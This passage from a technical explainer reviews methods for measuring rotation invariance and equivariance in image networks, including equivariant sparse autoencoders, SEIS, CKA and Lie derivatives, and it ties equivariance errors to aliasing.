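The blocks for the edge all differ, those for the line repeat after 180°, and those for the dot are all the same. Gorton compared blocks by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In mixed3b, the blocks of curve features matched only after a full 360° turn, while those of a line feature also matched after 180°.

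Nothing in the training forces one block to resemble another, so the method did not build in this difference. But a straight line turned by 180° is the same picture, so any network would respond to it in the same way. The match identifies the pattern's own symmetry, which is useful for sorting features. Matching blocks would show that the network itself discards an angle only if the pattern looked different after the turn.

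To group features into families, Gorton reordered the blocks of one feature to match each rotation or flip, compared each version with another feature, and kept the highest cosine similarity. Two curve features at different angles score high because one of the reorderings aligns them. On a two-dimensional map that placed similar features close together, the groups largely matched the families that Olah and colleagues had sorted by hand. The map for an ordinary sparse autoencoder had less distinct groups, but it used plain cosine similarity, which treats a curve and its rotated copy as different. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the similarity measure rather than the crosscoder's features.

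The evidence comes from one layer of one network and is mostly visual. It consists of the maps and of block comparisons for three features. The fixed set of angles also limits what the method can find. A pattern that repeats every 120° would not match itself cleanly, because the nearest angles in the set are 112.5° and 135°.

Crosscoders can create differences between blocks, too. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) warns that the usual sparsity penalty encourages a feature's blocks to have different lengths. That penalty adds up the lengths of the blocks, so it is 2 for two blocks of length 1, but only 1.41 for one block of length 1.41 and an empty one. Gorton's penalty uses the length of the whole column of blocks, which is 1.41 in both cases, so this problem probably doesn't apply. Still, cosine similarity ignores length, so a block that is almost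 zero can appear to match a strong one.

In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025, revised 2026), Erdogan and Lucic object that a group crosscoder is invariant by construction. During training, its encoder receives responses only to the original images, and each feature has a single strength for all 32 versions. The dictionary also grows with the number of rotations.

### Equivariant sparse autoencoders

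Erdogan and Lucic instead separate what is in the image from how the image is turned. They assume that rotating an image leaves the features' strengths unchanged and turns their directions in a way that a matrix M can describe. If ψ(x) is the layer's response to image x, and gx is the image after a quarter turn, then

ψ(gx) ≈ M ψ(x) = Σ fᵢ M dᵢ.

For the four edge detectors, the quarter-turn matrix M moves every response one place along the list. A half turn is M applied twice. A second matrix represents mirror flips.

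The autoencoder and the matrix train separately. M starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and training adjusts it so that applying it p times predicts the response after p quarter turns. For the autoencoder, with encoder E and decoder D, Erdogan and Lucic tried three ways to make the strengths ignore rotation:

- The canonical loss, ‖ψ(x) − D(E(ψ(gx)))‖², makes the autoencoder reconstruct the response to the original image from the response to a turned one.
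- The latent loss adds ‖E(ψ(x)) − E(ψ(gx))‖² to the usual reconstruction error, so that both images should give the same strengths.
- The output loss adds ‖D(E(ψ(x))) − D(E(ψ(gx)))‖² instead, so that both should give the same reconstruction.

All three push the features towards invariance whether or not the network has invariant features. The encoder has a ReLU layer, so it could pool rotated detectors that the network never combines. An invariant feature in such a dictionary is therefore not evidence that the network has one. Showing that it does would take another test, such as finding a later unit whose weights pool the same detectors.

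How well M fits is better evidence about the network, because M could fit poorly. Erdogan and Lucic tested the fit on three image datasets. Their Shapes dataset has drawings with one of eight shapes in each quadrant, and the other two contain photographs of galaxies and blood cells. The table gives the share of variance in the responses to turned images that M explains, for quarter turns. The next column gives the share explained by assuming that the responses don't change, and the last gives the share of the remaining variance that M explains.

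| Images and network | M | No change | Remainder explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, convolutional | 0.993 | 0.176 | 99% |
| Shapes, fully connected (MLP) | 0.998 | 0.668 | 99% |
| Shapes, vision transformer | 0.981 | 0.950 | 62% |
| Galaxies, convolutional | 0.942 | 0.908 | 37% |
| Blood cells, vision transformer | 0.883 | 0.777 | 48% |

On Shapes, M explains over 97% of the variance in all three networks, with or without mirror flips. But for the transformer, assuming no change already explains 95%. The two nearly perfect fits come from small networks that Erdogan and Lucic trained on randomly rotated shapes. For the three larger networks, which were trained on photographs, M leaves between about two fifths and two thirds of the remaining change unexplained.

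To check whether the autoencoder finds the right features, Erdogan and Lucic built artificial responses by combining 8 to 32 known features in 16 dimensions. As the number of features grew, equivariant autoencoders found the true directions and detected active features better than ordinary autoencoders, but reconstructed the responses less accurately. This test favours the method because the artificial features had fixed strengths and directions that turned under a matrix, as the method assumes. When Erdogan and Lucic chose at random which version of each feature counted as upright, the average cosine similarity between found and true directions was still between 0.73 and 0.88.

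Real networks have no list of true features, so Erdogan and Lucic measured how useful the autoencoders' reconstructions were. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the reconstructions to answer 180 yes-or-no questions about the Shapes images. The scores below are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and fall with both missed shapes and false alarms. They are averaged over the three networks for quarter turns, with eight features active at a time. Each pair gives the best non-equivariant autoencoder first and the best equivariant one second.

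| Question | Reconstruction from 1 feature | Reconstruction from 16 features |
|---|---|---|
| Is the shape present? | 0.357, 0.465 | 0.829, 0.872 |
| Is it at a given angle? | 0.094, 0.465 | 0.806, 0.891 |
| Is it in a given quadrant? | 0.022, 0.112 | 0.629, 0.665 |
| Is it at that angle in that quadrant? | 0.008, 0.103 | 0.689, 0.736 |

The equivariant autoencoders performed better than ordinary ones in almost every comparison. One exception was the test with mirror flips and 16 features, where an ordinary autoencoder with four times as many features scored 0.639 on the quadrant question and the best equivariant one scored 0.599.

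The large gap on the angle question probably overstates the equivariant method's advantage. To reconstruct the response to a turned image, the method has to be given the angle of the turn, which determines how many times to apply M. The ordinary autoencoders aren't given the angle. The question of whether a shape is present gives a fairer comparison, because the answer doesn't depend on the angle. On that question, the equivariant method's advantage with 16 features is about four points out of a hundred.

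For galaxies and blood cells, the probes used only the features' strengths, without M. Equivariant autoencoders again gave the most accurate probes, and on galaxies these were as accurate as probes trained directly on the network's responses. But ordinary autoencoders reconstructed the responses better on both datasets. Of the three equivariant losses, the latent loss gave the best reconstructions and the least accurate probes on galaxies, but the most accurate probes on blood cells.

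An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct images better but learn less useful features, at least for labels like these. A galaxy's type and a blood cell's type don't depend on the angle of the picture, so a dictionary can discard the angle without doing worse on these tests. An ordinary autoencoder has to use some of its few active features to record the angle, which improves the reconstruction but doesn't help the probe.

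## Measuring invariance and equivariance across a whole layer

Researchers can also measure how a whole layer responds to rotation without first splitting its responses into features. Equivariance is harder to test than invariance, because almost any layer is equivariant in a loose sense. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) point out that if a layer's responses are enough to reconstruct the image, there is always an operation g′ that turns them into the responses to the rotated image, because g′ can reconstruct the image, rotate it and run the layer again. Even raw pixels are perfectly equivariant to quarter turns. A useful measure therefore has to restrict g′ to simple operations, and the choice of operations determines which kinds of equivariance it can find.

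### Matching each unit with a rotated partner

One simple restriction is that g′ may rotate the maps and swap units, but not mix them. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, used this restriction to automate the search for rotated families that Olah and colleagues had made by hand. Let f(x)_c be the map of unit c for image x, and let g f(x)_c be the same map after a rotation g. The scores for each unit are

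invariance = corr( f(gx)_c , g f(x)_c )
equivariance = max over c′ of corr( f(gx)_c , g f(x)_c′ ).

The invariance score compares the unit with itself, and the equivariance score compares it with whichever unit in the layer matches best. A layer's score is the average over its units. A dot detector scores 1 on both. A detector for edges with the light side on top has a low invariance score, but its equivariance score is 1 if the layer also contains the matching detector for edges with the light side on the left.

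Bruintjes and colleagues print the invariance formula without the step that rotates the original map. Without that step, even a perfectly invariant dot detector would usually score below 1, because its map turns with the image.

The function corr is the Pearson correlation, which subtracts each map's average before comparing the maps. Earlier studies often used cosine similarity, which does not subtract the average. For example, the four-position maps (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) are unrelated, since a high value in one does not help predict the value at the same position in the other. Their Pearson correlation is 0, but their cosine similarity is 0.5. Adding 5 to every value gives (6, 6, 5, 5) and (6, 5, 6, 5). The correlation is still 0, but the cosine similarity rises to 121/122, or about 0.99.

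Average responses differ between layers, so cosine similarity can make one layer look more invariant than another just because its units are more active. Bruintjes and colleagues checked this in a ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10 images. Across the network's blocks, cosine similarity scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the average response size, compared with 0.11 for Pearson correlation scores.

Pearson correlation ignores the overall strength of a unit's response. If a rotation halves the response at every position, the correlation is still 1, so investigators should also compare the average responses before and after the rotation.

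To test the scores, Bruintjes and colleagues built two three-layer networks by hand. In one, every filter was a round Gaussian blob, so every unit should be invariant. In the other, they cut corners off the blobs to make the filters rotated copies of one another. Both networks scored as expected from their design.

They then trained a seven-layer network, with 20 units per layer, on three versions of a handwritten-digit dataset. They left out the digits 0, 1, 6 and 8, because a digit like 8 looks much the same after a half turn and could teach the network some invariance. The first version had upright digits. The second had digits rotated by random quarter turns, and the network had to name the digit. In the third, the network had to name both the digit and its angle, which makes 24 classes.

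In the early and middle layers, equivariance was much higher than invariance in all three cases, so these layers contain many rotated copies of features but few units that are individually invariant to rotation. Equivariance fell with depth until the last stage, where the network averages each map over all positions. It rose again at that stage in the two networks trained on rotated digits. The task made no clear difference before the late layers. A network therefore doesn't need rotated training images to learn rotated copies of its early features, since upright digits already contain strokes in many directions.

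Bruintjes and colleagues also tested six networks trained on ImageNet, four of them convolutional. The convolutional networks had more rotation equivariance in their intermediate layers than the vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer, a network that processes patches without convolution or attention. The order partly reversed at the final stage, where the vision transformer was among the networks with the highest scores, while Inception-v3 and ResNeXt-101, which had the most equivariance earlier on, had the least. A network's final answers therefore don't reliably indicate how its intermediate layers represent rotation.

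On the square grid of map positions, unit matching works only for quarter turns. It also allows each unit only one partner. If a layer represents the rotated feature with a combination of units, as it would under superposition, no single unit matches well and the score is too low.

Wide layers can also score too high by chance, at least if the program picks the best partner separately for each image. For unrelated maps with 49 independent positions, the best of 20 correlations averages about 0.27, and the best of 2,000 averages about 0.47. Running the same matching on maps from unrelated images would show how much of a score comes from chance.

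### Fitting a linear map

Lenc and Vedaldi allow g′ to mix units. They fit a matrix A, much like Erdogan and Lucic's M, and a list of offsets b such that

f(gx) ≈ A f(x) + b

for all images.

Fitting A can go wrong because it has so many entries. Lenc and Vedaldi first tried the method on histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), a hand-designed description of an image that counts the edge directions in each small block. Even for a 5 × 5 array of blocks, A had about a million entries, and with only 1,000 training images, ordinary least squares overfitted badly. Allowing only five non-zero entries in each row, or 0.2% of the total, worked best. This version recovered the half turn exactly, because a half turn only reorders the histogram. A quarter turn is not exact, because most HOG programs use nine bins for edge direction. If the bins divide 180° equally, a quarter turn moves each direction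 by four and a half bins.

For convolutional networks, Lenc and Vedaldi built the map in two steps. The first moves each response to its rotated position. The second applies a small bank of filters, the same at every position, which mixes the units. They inserted this map at one of AlexNet's five convolutional layers, as follows:

1. Rotate a photograph and run the network up to the chosen layer.
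2. Apply the map, which should undo the effect of the rotation on the responses.
3. Pass the result to the rest of the unchanged network.
4. Adjust only the map, so that the network names the photograph correctly.

AlexNet misclassified 43% of upright photographs and 75% of photographs turned by 90°. The table gives the error on turned photographs with a fitted map at each layer. Its last two columns give the share of units that Lenc and Vedaldi counted as approximately invariant.

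| Layer | Error with map | Invariant to quarter turn | Invariant to left-right flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 44% | 44% | 54% |
| Conv2 | 46% | 11% | 51% |
| Conv3 | 47% | 31% | 62% |
| Conv4 | 49% | 26% | 89% |
| Conv5 | 53% | 22% | 99.6% |

In the first layer, a linear map almost completely undoes the effect of a quarter turn. By the fifth layer, such a map fails to recover about a third of the accuracy lost to the rotation. During training, the network became invariant to left-right flips but not to quarter turns, which are rare in photographs.

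To count invariant units, Lenc and Vedaldi ranked them by how well each unit's own response, rather than those of other units, predicted its response after the transformation. Starting with the highest-ranked units, they replaced as many rows of the map as they could with rows that used only the unit itself, without making classification more than 5% worse. The share of units counted as invariant therefore depends on how much error the later layers tolerate. This may explain why 44% of first-layer units count as invariant to quarter turns, although Bruintjes and colleagues found little invariance in early layers. Colour detectors without a preferred angle may also contribute.

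In a longer version of the paper under the same title, Lenc and Vedaldi (2018) separated the map's two steps, moving the responses to their rotated positions and swapping the units. If the first step is enough to restore accuracy, the units themselves are invariant to the rotation. In early layers, this step alone made accuracy much worse. For example, a circle looks the same after a quarter turn, but moving its responses back without swapping the units puts responses to vertical lines at the top and bottom, so later layers receive the pattern for a starburst.

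The longer version also covers VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In all three networks, a fitted map worked well in the first few layers and less well in layers with little spatial detail. ResNet-50 keeps spatial detail deeper into the network, and a map undid the transformations better in its deeper layers than in those of the other two networks.

How well a map performs depends on what it is trained to do. In a test with upside-down mirror images, the map that best reproduced the responses from the third layer onwards was not the map that gave the best classification. A map with a small reconstruction error may therefore still lose details that later layers need. A map trained on the labels, on the other hand, might learn a new way to classify rotated photographs instead of undoing the rotation. With 3 × 3 filters, a map for the fifth layer's 256 units has about 590,000 weights, enough to make this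 a real possibility.

*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) objects that the method needs an optimisation for every layer and that its results are hard to interpret. A poor fit is particularly ambiguous because the layer may have lost information, g′ may not be linear, or the training may have failed.

### SEIS and positions in the map

*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026), short for subspace-based equivariance and invariance scores, measures whether the spatial pattern of a layer's responses survives a transformation and whether the pattern stays in the same place. It doesn't require training a map for each rotation.

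The method first rearranges the responses into a table with one row for each position in the map and one column for each combination of image and unit. For 100 images and 64 units with 8 × 8 maps, the table has 64 rows and 6,400 columns. A second table holds the responses to the transformed images. To remove noise, the method then reduces each table to the combinations of rows needed to explain 99% of the variance.

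It then applies canonical correlation analysis. This looks for a weighted sum of positions in the first table, with weights w₁, and another in the second table, with weights v₁, whose values across the columns have the highest possible correlation, ρ₁. It then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. With r pairs, the scores are

equivariance = (1/r) Σ ρᵢ
invariance = (1/r) Σ ρᵢ · |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|.

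For example, a clockwise quarter turn of a 2 × 2 map moves the top-left value to the top right. The top-left position in the first table then correlates perfectly with the top-right position in the second. Each of the other three positions also correlates perfectly with the position its value moves to, so the equivariance score is 1. But the weights in w and v are on different positions, so their cosine and the invariance score are both 0.

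This comparison works only if w and v refer to positions. The printed formula instead uses weights on the reduced combinations of rows, which could give a high invariance score even when every position has moved. In Lin and colleagues' tests, rotated maps scored low, so their program presumably converts the weights back to positions.

SEIS therefore defines invariance differently from unit matching. SEIS gives a dot detector a low invariance score because the detector's map turns with the image.

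Lin and colleagues validated the scores on feature maps from a convolutional layer. Unchanged maps scored close to 1 on both measures. When they rotated, shifted or rescaled the maps directly, equivariance stayed above 0.85 but invariance fell sharply. Random maps scored close to 0 on both.

They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and compared its responses to original and transformed photographs. The equivariance score was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while the invariance score rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Both scores settled within the first 10 of 200 passes through the training data.

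These scores reflect shifts and rescaling as well as rotation, because each test image was randomly turned by up to 15°, shifted by up to 5% of its width and rescaled by up to 10%. Part of the rise in invariance may come from the coarser maps in deep layers. In a photograph 32 pixels wide, a 15° turn moves a point at the middle of one side by about 4 pixels. That is about four positions in a first-layer map at full resolution, but only half a position in a 4 × 4 map, the usual size at the end of a ResNet adapted to such small images. Measuring an untrained network would show how much of the rise this explains.

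Training on images transformed in the same ways raised both scores in the deep layers, equivariance from about 0.4 to 0.6 and invariance from about 0.3 to 0.4. The size of the invariance gain is uncertain because Lin and colleagues report two values for the deepest layer without this augmentation, 0.28 in the comparison with the augmented network and 0.34 in the measurements of standard training. The difference between these values is about half as large as the gain they attribute to augmentation. They don't explain the discrepancy, which could come from separate training runs, different random test transformations or other details of the training.

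Not every architecture shows falling equivariance and rising invariance. In networks trained on ImageNet, equivariance fell from 0.94 to 0.51 across the layers of a ResNet-101, but in a vision transformer it began at 0.44, rose to about 0.59 in the middle layers and ended at 0.47. The transformer's invariance never exceeded about 0.06. Removing or scrambling the information about where each patch came from reduced the transformer's average equivariance from 0.56 to between 0.45 and 0.47.

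### Rotations that swap units

SEIS can seriously underestimate equivariance in layers that contain rotated families of detectors. Each column of its tables belongs to one unit, so it compares a unit's responses only with the same unit's responses after the transformation. After a quarter turn, a vertical edge excites the detector for horizontal edges. The information is still in the layer, but it has moved to another column, so the equivariance score falls as if the information had been lost. Lin and colleagues' validation could not reveal this problem, because they transformed the maps directly, which left every response in its own unit. Rotations of up to 15° also move few responses to other units, since most edge detectors still respond to an edge tilted by that much.

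Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, using a network built to be exactly equivariant, in which rotations mix units as well as moving positions. SEIS detected the change of position but scored the mixing of units as a loss of information. The paper proposes another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between images rather than the responses themselves.

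To calculate CKA, take the layer's responses to a set of images, subtract the average response, and multiply and sum the responses for every pair of images. This gives a table of similarities K. The rotated images give a second table K′. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

CKA = Σ K·K′ / √(Σ K² · Σ K′²).

With four edge detectors, two patches might give (5, 1, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 0, 0). Before subtracting the averages, their similarity is 15 + 3 = 18. After a quarter turn the responses are (0, 5, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 3, 0), and the similarity is still 18. Any g′ that preserves lengths and angles leaves the similarities unchanged, so CKA is 1, and computing it doesn't require knowing or fitting g′. A value below 1 rules out exact equivariance of this kind. If the value is 1, some such operation fits the images tested, but the layer could be invariant rather than equivariant, since unchanged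 responses also give 1.

Schlesinger and colleagues applied CKA to standard networks trained for several tasks, with and without rotated training data. Training on rotated data raised the last layer's score on most tasks. The exception was adding colour to photographs, perhaps because that task depends more on texture than on position.

CKA also barely responds to some kinds of damage. Schlesinger and colleagues rotated images by 115° and reduced the resolution of an equivariant network's maps by dropping positions, which causes aliasing. The true equivariance error, which they could calculate because they knew g′, rose from 0.134 to 0.217, or to 0.153 when they blurred the maps before dropping positions. CKA stayed at about 0.999 throughout, because the damage changed every response slightly but left the similarities between images almost intact.

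### Comparison with the visual cortex

*Bridging tuning and invariance with equivariant neuronal representations* examines the same question in the mouse brain, using simultaneous recordings of many neurons in four visual areas. Hoeller, Zhong and colleagues (2025) published recordings from three mice in *Calcium imaging data for "Equivariant neuronal populations enable simultaneous tuning and invariance"*. The mice saw 92 objects at 15 orientations in two views, a total of 2,760 images.

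The study's framework defines equivariance more narrowly than Lenc and Vedaldi's, requiring that rotating the image produce a corresponding rotation of the population's responses. A population can meet this definition while being tuned to orientation, invariant to it or something in between. In the mouse, the responses were both tuned and invariant, and they became more invariant in higher areas. Common convolutional networks similarly became more invariant from layer to layer, but they were not rotation-equivariant.

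This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence for rotated families in convolutional networks. Partial matches count toward the unit-matching score, and a fitted linear map can be any matrix, so a network can do fairly well on both measures without meeting the stricter definition. The choice of angles may also matter, because quarter turns are the easiest rotations for a network on a square pixel grid. If the 15 orientations are evenly spaced around the circle, they are 24° apart, and no two of them differ by a quarter turn.

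Evidence from monkeys is weaker, and it concerns objects turned in depth. *Rotation Equivariance in Primate IT Cortex* (2024) examined the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. The most equivariant combination of neural responses was more equivariant than chance would predict, but no more so than a deep network or the pixels of the images. Because the pixels were at least as equivariant, the result does not show that this part of the brain computes an equivariant representation.

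### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on which change in the responses matters. Every measure also needs a control, because a high score can come from chance, the pixel grid or the image itself.

| Question | Measure | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Does the layer contain invariant units or rotated copies? | Unit matching with Pearson correlation, for quarter turns | Best matches between unrelated images |
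| Could the next layers undo the rotation with a linear step? | Fitted linear map | Moving positions without mixing units |
| Does the spatial pattern survive a small turn, and does it stay in place? | SEIS | An untrained network with maps of the same size |
| Does the layer keep the similarities between images, even if units swap or mix? | CKA | Shuffled image pairs and raw pixels |

Lie derivatives are a better choice for turns too small to move a response to the next map position, because they measure the rate of change directly. For quarter turns, SEIS and CKA together can help locate rotated families. If CKA is high but the SEIS equivariance score is low, the rotation has probably moved responses from one unit to another, and unit matching can then identify the pairs.

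## Measuring the effect of very small rotations and finding the layers that cause it

The Lie derivative is the rate at which a network's output departs from equivariance as the image begins to rotate. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) uses it to compare 410 pretrained classifiers and to trace their equivariance error to particular layers.

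### The rate at the start of a turn

Let g_t be a rotation by t radians, and let g′_t be the operation that the output should undergo when the image turns by t. Rotate the image, run the network, then undo g′_t. If the network is equivariant, the result is the same for every t. The Lie derivative is the rate at which the result changes at t = 0:

Lf(x) = d/dt [ (g′_t)⁻¹ f(g_t x) ] at t = 0.

A classifier's answer should stay the same, so for a classifier g′ does nothing, and Lf(x) is just the rate of change of the output. The local equivariance error (LEE) reduces these rates to one number:

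LEE = average over images x of ‖Lf(x)‖² / d,

where ‖Lf(x)‖² is the sum of the squared rates and d is the number of outputs.

For example, an image patch may have the gradient (gx, gy) = (3, 4). As the patch starts to rotate, gx changes by −gy = −4 per radian and gy by gx = 3 per radian. Since gx and gy are both positive, the sum |gx| + |gy| changes by −4 + 3 = −1 per radian. The gradient magnitude changes by (3 × (−4) + 4 × 3)/5 = 0. For this one patch, the LEE is 1 for the sum and 0 for the magnitude.

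A turn of 30° is 0.52 radians, so at the initial rate the sum would fall from 7 to 6.48. It falls instead to 5.56, almost three times as far, because the rate changes during the turn and reaches −4.37 by the end. The rate can also be zero by coincidence, which is one reason to average over many images. At a gradient of (3.5, 3.5), for example, the sum is at its peak, so its rate is 0 even though a turn in either direction lowers it.

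Gruver and colleagues prove that if the Lie derivative is zero for every possible image, the function is exactly equivariant to rotations of any size. This holds because a large rotation is a series of tiny ones, each starting from an image where the derivative is zero. A low LEE doesn't guarantee equivariance to large rotations, because it is an average over upright photographs and leaves out the tilted images that a large rotation passes through.

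### Computing the rate

A program can find the rate without choosing a small test angle:

1. Write the rotation as a function of the angle, with bilinear interpolation, so that the program can differentiate every pixel's brightness with respect to the angle.
2. Run the network on the rotated image.
3. If the output is a map, rotate it back by the same angle. Leave class probabilities as they are.
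4. Use automatic differentiation to find the derivative of the result at angle zero. The software applies the chain rule through every operation in the network, so the answer is exact up to rounding.
5. Square the rates and average them over outputs and images.

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes, and for one image the probability of the right class falls by 0.5 per radian while that of one wrong class rises by the same amount. The squared rates add up to 0.5, and dividing by the number of classes gives this image's contribution, 0.0005. A turn of 1° would change each of the two probabilities by slightly less than 0.01.

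The weak point is step 3, which assumes that the output either stays the same or turns like a picture. Schlesinger and colleagues tested networks that are exactly equivariant but whose units also mix when the image turns. LEE's assumptions produced a large error for all of them, even at angles where the true error was zero. In their tests on sets of points, a version of LEE that divides by the size of the output gave the best score, 0.25, to an untrained network and the worst, 1.00, to an exactly equivariant one. The untrained network's output barely depended on its input, as with the random networks that Kvinge and colleagues measured.

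The first objection doesn't affect LEE for a classifier's final probabilities, which should stay the same when the image rotates. It matters more for the intermediate layers.

### Dividing the error among the layers

If a network applies h and then f, the Lie derivative follows a chain rule:

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + J · (Lh)(x).

The Jacobian J is a table of the rates at which f's outputs change with its inputs. Applying the rule repeatedly splits the whole network's equivariance error into one term per layer. Each term is that layer's equivariance error multiplied by the Jacobian of all the layers after it, which can amplify or cancel that error.

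In the gradient example, the first layer computes gx and gy, and the second combines them. If the pair (3, 4) should stay the same when the image turns, the first layer's error is (−4, 3). For the sum of absolute values, J is (1, 1), and the error that reaches the output is −4 + 3 = −1. For the gradient magnitude, J is (0.6, 0.8), and the same first-layer error produces an output error of −2.4 + 2.4 = 0.

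Suppose instead that the pair should rotate like an arrow, as it actually does. The first layer then has no error, and the whole −1 comes from the second layer. The total is the same, but the error is now assigned to a different layer. Any division of the error among layers therefore depends on an assumption about how the middle layers should respond.

Gruver and colleagues assumed that the feature maps rotate with the image and that units do not swap. Computing each full Jacobian would have been cumbersome, so they estimated the size of each layer's term from its products with 100 random vectors, then averaged the sizes over 20 images. Sizes ignore signs, so two layers that contribute 3 and −2 appear to contribute 5 in total, although their net effect is 1.

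For small shifts of the image, much of the error in convolutional networks came from downsampling and from pointwise nonlinearities such as ReLU. In vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, the patch embedding, which turns image patches into lists of numbers, contributed the most error. In a ResNet-50, each layer's share of the error was almost identical for shifts, rotations and changes of scale. Gruver and colleagues concluded that aliasing is the main cause of all these errors.

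### How a pixel grid creates false patterns

Eight pixels in a row can hold at most four cycles of light and dark. A wave with three cycles has the values 1, −0.71, 0, 0.71, −1, 0.71, 0, −0.71. A layer with a stride of 2 that keeps every second value outputs 1, 0, −1, 0, which is a wave with one cycle. Later layers can't distinguish this output from that of a wave that had one cycle to begin with.

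The false wave also moves incorrectly. If the original wave shifts one pixel to the right, the stored values become −0.71, −0.71, 0.71, 0.71, which is the one-cycle wave shifted three pixels to the left. Gruver and colleagues proved that for a shift, the squared error from each wave grows with its squared strength times (n′ − n)², where n is its true number of cycles and n′ the number after aliasing. Here n is 3 and n′ is −1, with the minus sign marking the reversed direction, so (n′ − n)² is 16. A wave that downsampling leaves unchanged adds no error. Blurring the map before downsampling weakens the waves that would alias, which is why it reduced the equivariance error in Schlesinger and colleagues' downsampling test.

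Pointwise nonlinearities cause aliasing even without downsampling. Squaring a three-cycle wave should give a constant plus a six-cycle wave, but a row of eight pixels can't represent six cycles, so the squared values follow a two-cycle wave instead. ReLU creates even finer waves because of its sharp corner. Shifting the image by half a pixel reveals this aliasing because the result then depends on the values between pixels. Whole-pixel shifts and quarter turns can't reveal it, because they only move values to other pixels, where the nonlinearity treats them as before.

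Patch embedding is an extreme case of downsampling. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that it is a convolution whose stride equals the width of a patch. With patches 16 pixels wide, the grid of patches can represent only waves that repeat every 32 pixels or more. A single blur strong enough to prevent aliasing would erase most of the useful detail, so Michaeli and Soudry split the downsampling into several smaller steps, each with a milder blur. They also changed the nonlinearities, normalisation and attention. Their small transformer then gave the same answer after a half-pixel shift for 98.7% of images, up from 82.0%, while its accuracy hardly changed (70.5% against 70.4%).

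A stride can also break equivariance by making a layer skip pixels on one side of the map. Edixhoven and colleagues proved that a layer stays exactly equivariant to quarter turns only if the input width minus the filter width is a multiple of the stride.

### Why aliasing breaks rotation, and what else does

Near any point, a small rotation is much like a small shift. A turn of 1° moves a point 10 pixels from the centre by 0.17 pixels and a point 50 pixels away by 0.87 pixels. Since these shifts are mostly fractions of a pixel, aliasing that causes errors under fractional shifts also causes errors under rotation. Schlesinger and colleagues found that the error shrank on finer grids. In a layer built to respect sixteen rotations, the error after a 45° turn, measured as 1 − CKA, was 0.00054 on a grid 29 pixels wide, 0.00005 at 57 pixels and zero to five decimal places at 113.

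Preventing aliasing is not enough for rotation, though, because a convolution with an oriented filter commutes with shifts but not with rotations. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* shows this difference in a network that generates faces. The test shifts or rotates the coarse input from which the network builds a picture, then checks whether the picture moves to match. The table converts the scores from decibels to a typical error per pixel, as a share of the brightness range.

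| Version of the generator | Error after a shift | Error after a rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Early version, with aliasing | 15% | 29% |
| Aliasing suppressed | 0.07% | 22% |
| Aliasing suppressed, no oriented filters | 0.05% | 0.9% |

Suppressing aliasing almost eliminated the shift error but barely reduced the rotation error. The rotation error fell only when the designers switched to 1 × 1 filters, which have no orientation, and made the blurs round.

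This complicates the conclusion that aliasing is the main cause of rotation error in classifiers. If oriented filters mattered much in ResNet-50, the filter layers should account for a larger share of the error for rotation than for shifts. Gruver and colleagues found almost no difference, which is reasonable evidence for aliasing, but they found this in one network, and the similar percentages could still have different causes.

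Aliasing can also occur between orientations. Some networks keep a separate response for each of 24 orientations and drop some of these responses in later layers. *Group Downsampling with Equivariant Anti-aliasing* (2025) smooths the responses across orientations before dropping any, which improved equivariance and accuracy on rotated digits and small photographs.

### The study of 410 classifiers

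Gruver and colleagues' collection included convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-based networks of widely varying sizes and training methods. Models that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to have lower equivariance error. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant than the others, even for the shifts that convolution is supposed to handle. The trend with accuracy also held for small rotations and for shearing, which slants the image.

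Several of the other findings are about shifts alone:

| Finding | Tested with |
|---|---|
| Accurate models are more equivariant | Shifts, rotation, shearing |
| Layers' shares of the error in ResNet-50 are similar across transformations | Shifts, rotation, scaling, hyperbolic rotation |
| Patch embedding contributes most in transformers and Mixers | Shifts |
| Larger models and larger training sets reduce the error | Shifts |
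| Better training methods reduce the error as much as added blurring, or more | Shifts |
| Equivariance is weaker on unfamiliar images | Transformation not named |

Gruver and colleagues measured the equivariance of models on ImageNet's training and test photographs, small photographs from CIFAR-100, and medical images of tissue and the retina. Models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and the gap grew as the images became less like the training data. Convolutional networks and transformers had similar gaps. A model that is stable on ordinary photographs may therefore be less stable on microscope slides, where orientation is arbitrary and stability matters more.

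Accurate models could have a lower LEE partly because they are more confident, but confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A class probability of 99% changes about 25 times less than one of 50% for the same small change in the underlying score. Extra confidence should therefore reduce the error for every transformation, yet the study found no significant correlation between accuracy and the error for stretching.

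### Later tests of the link with accuracy

In *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022) found a similar link for large rotations. They tested 150 ImageNet classifiers on images rotated by 90°, 180° and 270°. If a model predicted the same class before and after rotation, its score for that image was √(p · p′), where p and p′ are the probabilities it gave that class before and after. Otherwise the score was 0. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give a score of 0.6. Across models, the average score had a correlation above 0.9 with accuracy. The score is higher when the model is more confident, so part of this correlation may come from confidence rather than invariance. But how often the two predictions matched also correlated clearly with accuracy on the standard ImageNet test photographs.

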